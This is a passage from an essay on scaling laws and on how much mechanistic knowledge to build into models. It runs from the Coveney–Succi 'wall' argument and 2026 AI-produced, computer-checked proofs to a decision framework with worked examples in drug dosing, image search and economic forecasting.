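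Both studies are evidence against Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out, at least when the symmetry is exact, but they don't show that he is wrong about the largest models. Brehmer and colleagues point out that the biggest language models of the time used about 10²⁵ operations, a million times the most used in their own study. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks all had to fit on a single graphics card.

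### The "wall" facing language models

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, applied the same arithmetic to language models. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the loss falls as

L = (N/N_c)^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation, and N_c is a constant. The exponent α was 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation. Reducing the loss by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times the resources. Coveney and Succi compared this with the methods that scientists use in simulations.

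| Method | Exponent | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grid simulation in one dimension | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Random sampling (Monte Carlo) | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, generous estimate | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Language model, computation only | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

They concluded that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They did not predict that progress would stop, and called scaling "wall-free, for now", but they thought its cost made it unsustainable. One of their examples was GPT-4.5, a 2025 model whose developers relied on sheer size. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor and wrote better, but was hardly any better at mathematics and science.

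The weak point is the use of loss as a measure of error. After the words "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and no model could always predict which one the writer chose. Some loss therefore remains however good the model is, and a more realistic formula is

L = L₀ + A/N^α,

where L₀ is the unavoidable part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L₀ is 1.7, the avoidable part is 0.3 and α is 1/3, roughly the value that DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022. Making N eight times as large halves the avoidable part, which is all that any model could remove, to 0.15. The total falls from 2.00 to 1.85. Someone who ignored L₀ would calculate an exponent of 0.04 from these totals and conclude that halving the loss takes about 100 million times the resources. If the parameters and the data both have to grow eightfold, computation grows about 64-fold, which is expensive,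 but companies have managed such increases before.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, replied that L₀ doesn't help language models, because once it dominates, the total loss hardly changes. Their arithmetic is right, but it matters only if total loss is a good measure of how useful a model is. Coveney and Succi had already conceded that slightly wrong predictions of the next word are often harmless.

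Their reply also includes a theoretical reason for small exponents, from earlier work by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. Suppose a model has to approximate a smooth function of d variables. Divide the space of those variables into N small cubes with sides of length s, so that N = s^(−d), and fit a flat surface in each. The error in a cube is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to

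s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

If language has about 100 relevant dimensions, as Succi and colleagues suggest, the exponent is 0.04. It is even smaller for rough functions.

This supports using mechanism to reduce the number of variables. If a designer knows that two variables affect the answer only through their ratio, d falls from 2 to 1 and the exponent doubles. But the formula can't explain Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results. They point out that rotation accounts for only three of the roughly 3n coordinates of a molecule with n atoms. For 30 atoms, removing those three would raise 4/d from 0.044 to 0.046, but the measured exponent nearly tripled between their first and last designs. Exponents evidently depend heavily on how designers build a model, so predicting the future of AI from exponents measured in 2020 is risky.

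### What happened in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI (November 2026), the research institute that compiles it, reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. In September 2026, Epoch AI had estimated that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the new record gave no sign of levelling off. The index doesn't measure energy or money, so it can't show whether such progress is affordable in the long run.

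Coveney and Succi's claim about reliability is easier to test, because one wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that on 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for a single agent. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

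According to the same article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described a further proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge, which needs no outside force and was made with a great deal of help from AI.

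The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported similar results in his field. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the 1970s. All three proofs came with versions that a computer can check.

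In mathematics, then, systems built on language models can meet scientific standards of reliability when a computer checks their work. This counts against Coveney and Succi's doubts about agents built from language models, which they thought "highly unlikely" to lead to a sustainable, scalable strategy. It doesn't show that the cost is sustainable, or refute their calculations, which covered only plain language models. Coveney and Succi also suggested a way forward similar to the one that worked, in which a language model proposes the next step and other parts of the system evaluate it.

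*Coupled Scaling* (2026) treats a wall in progress as specific to one task, one resource and one range of budgets, and conjectures that changing a model's structure allows further progress. The move from larger models to models that reason and check their work fits this conjecture, but nobody has yet tested it with matched experiments.

### Why it matters that a computer can check a proof

Suppose an AI system solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000. In 10,000 attempts it has a 99.995% chance of solving it at least once, and a reliable checker will find the solution. Without a checker, an attempt picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being correct.

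An imperfect checker is much less useful. If it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones from the 10,000 attempts will pass. Only 9% of the accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't change this.

Proof checkers such as Lean almost never accept a wrong proof, and they need little computing power. Developers can also use them in training to automatically check a program's answers to millions of problems. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, much as a team has to confirm that its labels record what it wants to know.

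Few questions about the physical or social world have a check like this. Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, but by then people have already acted on the forecast. Testing a new drug takes years, and nobody can observe how the economy would have developed under a different interest rate.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Coveney and Highfield likewise complain that, outside coding and mathematics, there are no agreed measures of how reliable a reasoning model's explanations are. Computer-checked proofs are therefore strong evidence about what AI can do when answers are easy to check, but much weaker evidence about how well it can predict a patient's response to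 a drug.

Researchers can sometimes make a problem easier to check. If chemists have an accurate simulation of how molecules bind, they can use it to test proposed drugs, as Coveney's group does. Because the simulation supplies the mechanism, the model that proposes the drugs can be as general as Sutton would like.

### Equations have makers too

Coveney and Highfield's complaint about designers also applies to mechanistic models, because someone has to choose which variables to put in an equation and what to leave out. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, although fluids consist of molecules. Engineers have used this simplification successfully for well over a century, but it fails in very thin gases, such as the air at the edge of space, where molecules seldom collide.

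The problem is worse in biology, where much of the mechanism is unknown. Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues (2024) write in *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* that models with explicit biological knowledge are easier to interpret and can work with little data, but are limited by how accurate that knowledge is. Cells control many proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them, but nobody knows the function of more than 95% of the known attachments in human cells. A modeller who draws a diagram of only the attachments whose function is known leaves out nearly all of them. Those in the diagram may also be a biased selection, if biologists return to familiar proteins as chemists return to familiar amines.

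An equation at least shows its assumptions. Anyone who reads the pendulum equation can see that it has no friction term, and can then measure the friction. If nobody recorded the angles, a reader can't tell from a list of a million periods that every swing was small. Visible assumptions help only if somebody checks them, and people may check an equation less carefully because it seems authoritative.

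A team can guard against this by building two models with different simplifications. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because their makers may share a mistaken assumption. Lobentanzer and colleagues conclude that biologists should ask which prior knowledge to include, when and how, instead of whether to include it.

### Five questions

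A team can use the following questions to decide how much mechanism to build in.

1. Does anyone know the governing laws? If so, and if a computer can solve the equations quickly enough, the team should use them and estimate only the constants. If people know part of the mechanism, the team can build in that part and learn the rest. A rule of thumb is better used for choosing inputs and test cases, because a network can't correct a false rule that it is forced to obey.
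2. Will people use the model beyond its data? If they won't, a data-driven model may be enough, as it was for predicting how long cement takes to thicken. If they will, the team needs a mechanism that covers whatever is going to change. Knowing the law of gravity, for example, doesn't help to predict air resistance at higher speeds.
3. Can the team gather or generate broad data? If it can, it has less need to build a mechanism into the model, though it may need one to generate the data.
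4. Can someone check the outputs before acting on them? If checking is cheap and reliable, the team can use a very general model and reject its mistakes. If it isn't, the model has to be right more often by itself.
5. What does an error cost? If errors are cheap, the team can release a simple model and improve it from experience. If they are expensive, it should pay for external validation and for better mechanistic knowledge.

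The answers can conflict. When errors have serious consequences and nobody knows the laws, inventing a mechanism only adds a new source of error, and the team should restrict what people use the model for. Whatever it decides, the team should test the model with and without the mechanism on cases outside the training range, since built-in knowledge that sounds right can still make predictions worse.

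### Drug dosing, image search and an economic forecast

| Question | Drug dosing | Image search | Economic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the laws? | Partly | No | Only accounting rules |
| Will people use it beyond the data? | Yes, for unusual patients | Yes, but new pictures are easy to add | Yes, in crises and after policy changes |
| Can the team get broad data? | Only slowly, and some experiments would be unethical | Yes | No |
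| Can someone check the output? | Partly, with blood tests | Yes, at a glance | Months later, or never |
| What does an error cost? | Possibly a life | Usually a few seconds | Possibly many jobs |
| How much mechanism? | A mechanistic core | Very little | Accounting rules, plus several rival theories for policy |

Suppose a hospital gives a drug by continuous drip, and the drug leaves the body only through the kidneys. Its concentration in the blood settles at

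C = R/CL,

where R is the rate of the drip and CL, the clearance, is the volume of blood that the kidneys clean each hour. With invented numbers, a drip of 50 milligrams an hour and a clearance of 5 litres an hour give 10 milligrams per litre. A patient with a quarter of the usual kidney function has a clearance of 1.25 litres an hour, so the same drip gives 40 milligrams per litre, four times the intended level.

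If the hospital's records include only patients with clearances between 4 and 6 litres an hour, a straight line fits the data well but predicts about 18 milligrams per litre for this patient. The records could also mislead if doctors give frail patients smaller doses, because a model may then learn that small doses lead to bad outcomes, much as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective.

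The hospital should therefore build in the equation and use a data-driven model for what the equation doesn't specify, such as how clearance depends on age and weight. The doctor can then give a cautious first dose and use a blood test to correct the estimate for that patient. Succi and Coveney wrote that in personalised medicine, statistical knowledge will never replace modelling the individual patient. That is good advice here, although the doctor still needs statistics from other patients to choose the first dose.

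For image search, no equation describes what a cat looks like. The team should focus on labels and coverage, because it can collect pictures of almost anything and users can see at once whether a result is wrong. Even a simple built-in symmetry needs care. A network that treats mirror images as identical may recognize cats well, but it can't tell a "b" from a "d".

If the police used the same system to identify suspects, an error could put an innocent person in prison, and an officer could not confirm a match just by looking. There would still be no mechanism worth adding. The police would need tests on the kinds of people and cameras they deal with, and independent evidence before any arrest.

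A country's total output is, by definition, the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports, and an economic forecasting model should obey this rule exactly. Forecasters have no comparable law for how people decide what to spend. The United States has only about 300 quarters of data on national output since 1947, and nobody can rerun any of them. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that old data can also mislead anyone planning a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

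For a forecast of next quarter's growth, a simple data-driven model that obeys the accounting rules is a reasonable choice, because the forecaster can check its accuracy within months. Its stated range should be wider than a bell curve would give, because crises happen more often than a bell curve implies. To estimate the effect of a new policy, forecasters need a theory of how people will react. Since they can't be sure which theory is right, they should run several and report the whole range of results. If the results differ on whether a change in interest rates would raise or lower employment, a central bank could make a small change first and watch what happens.
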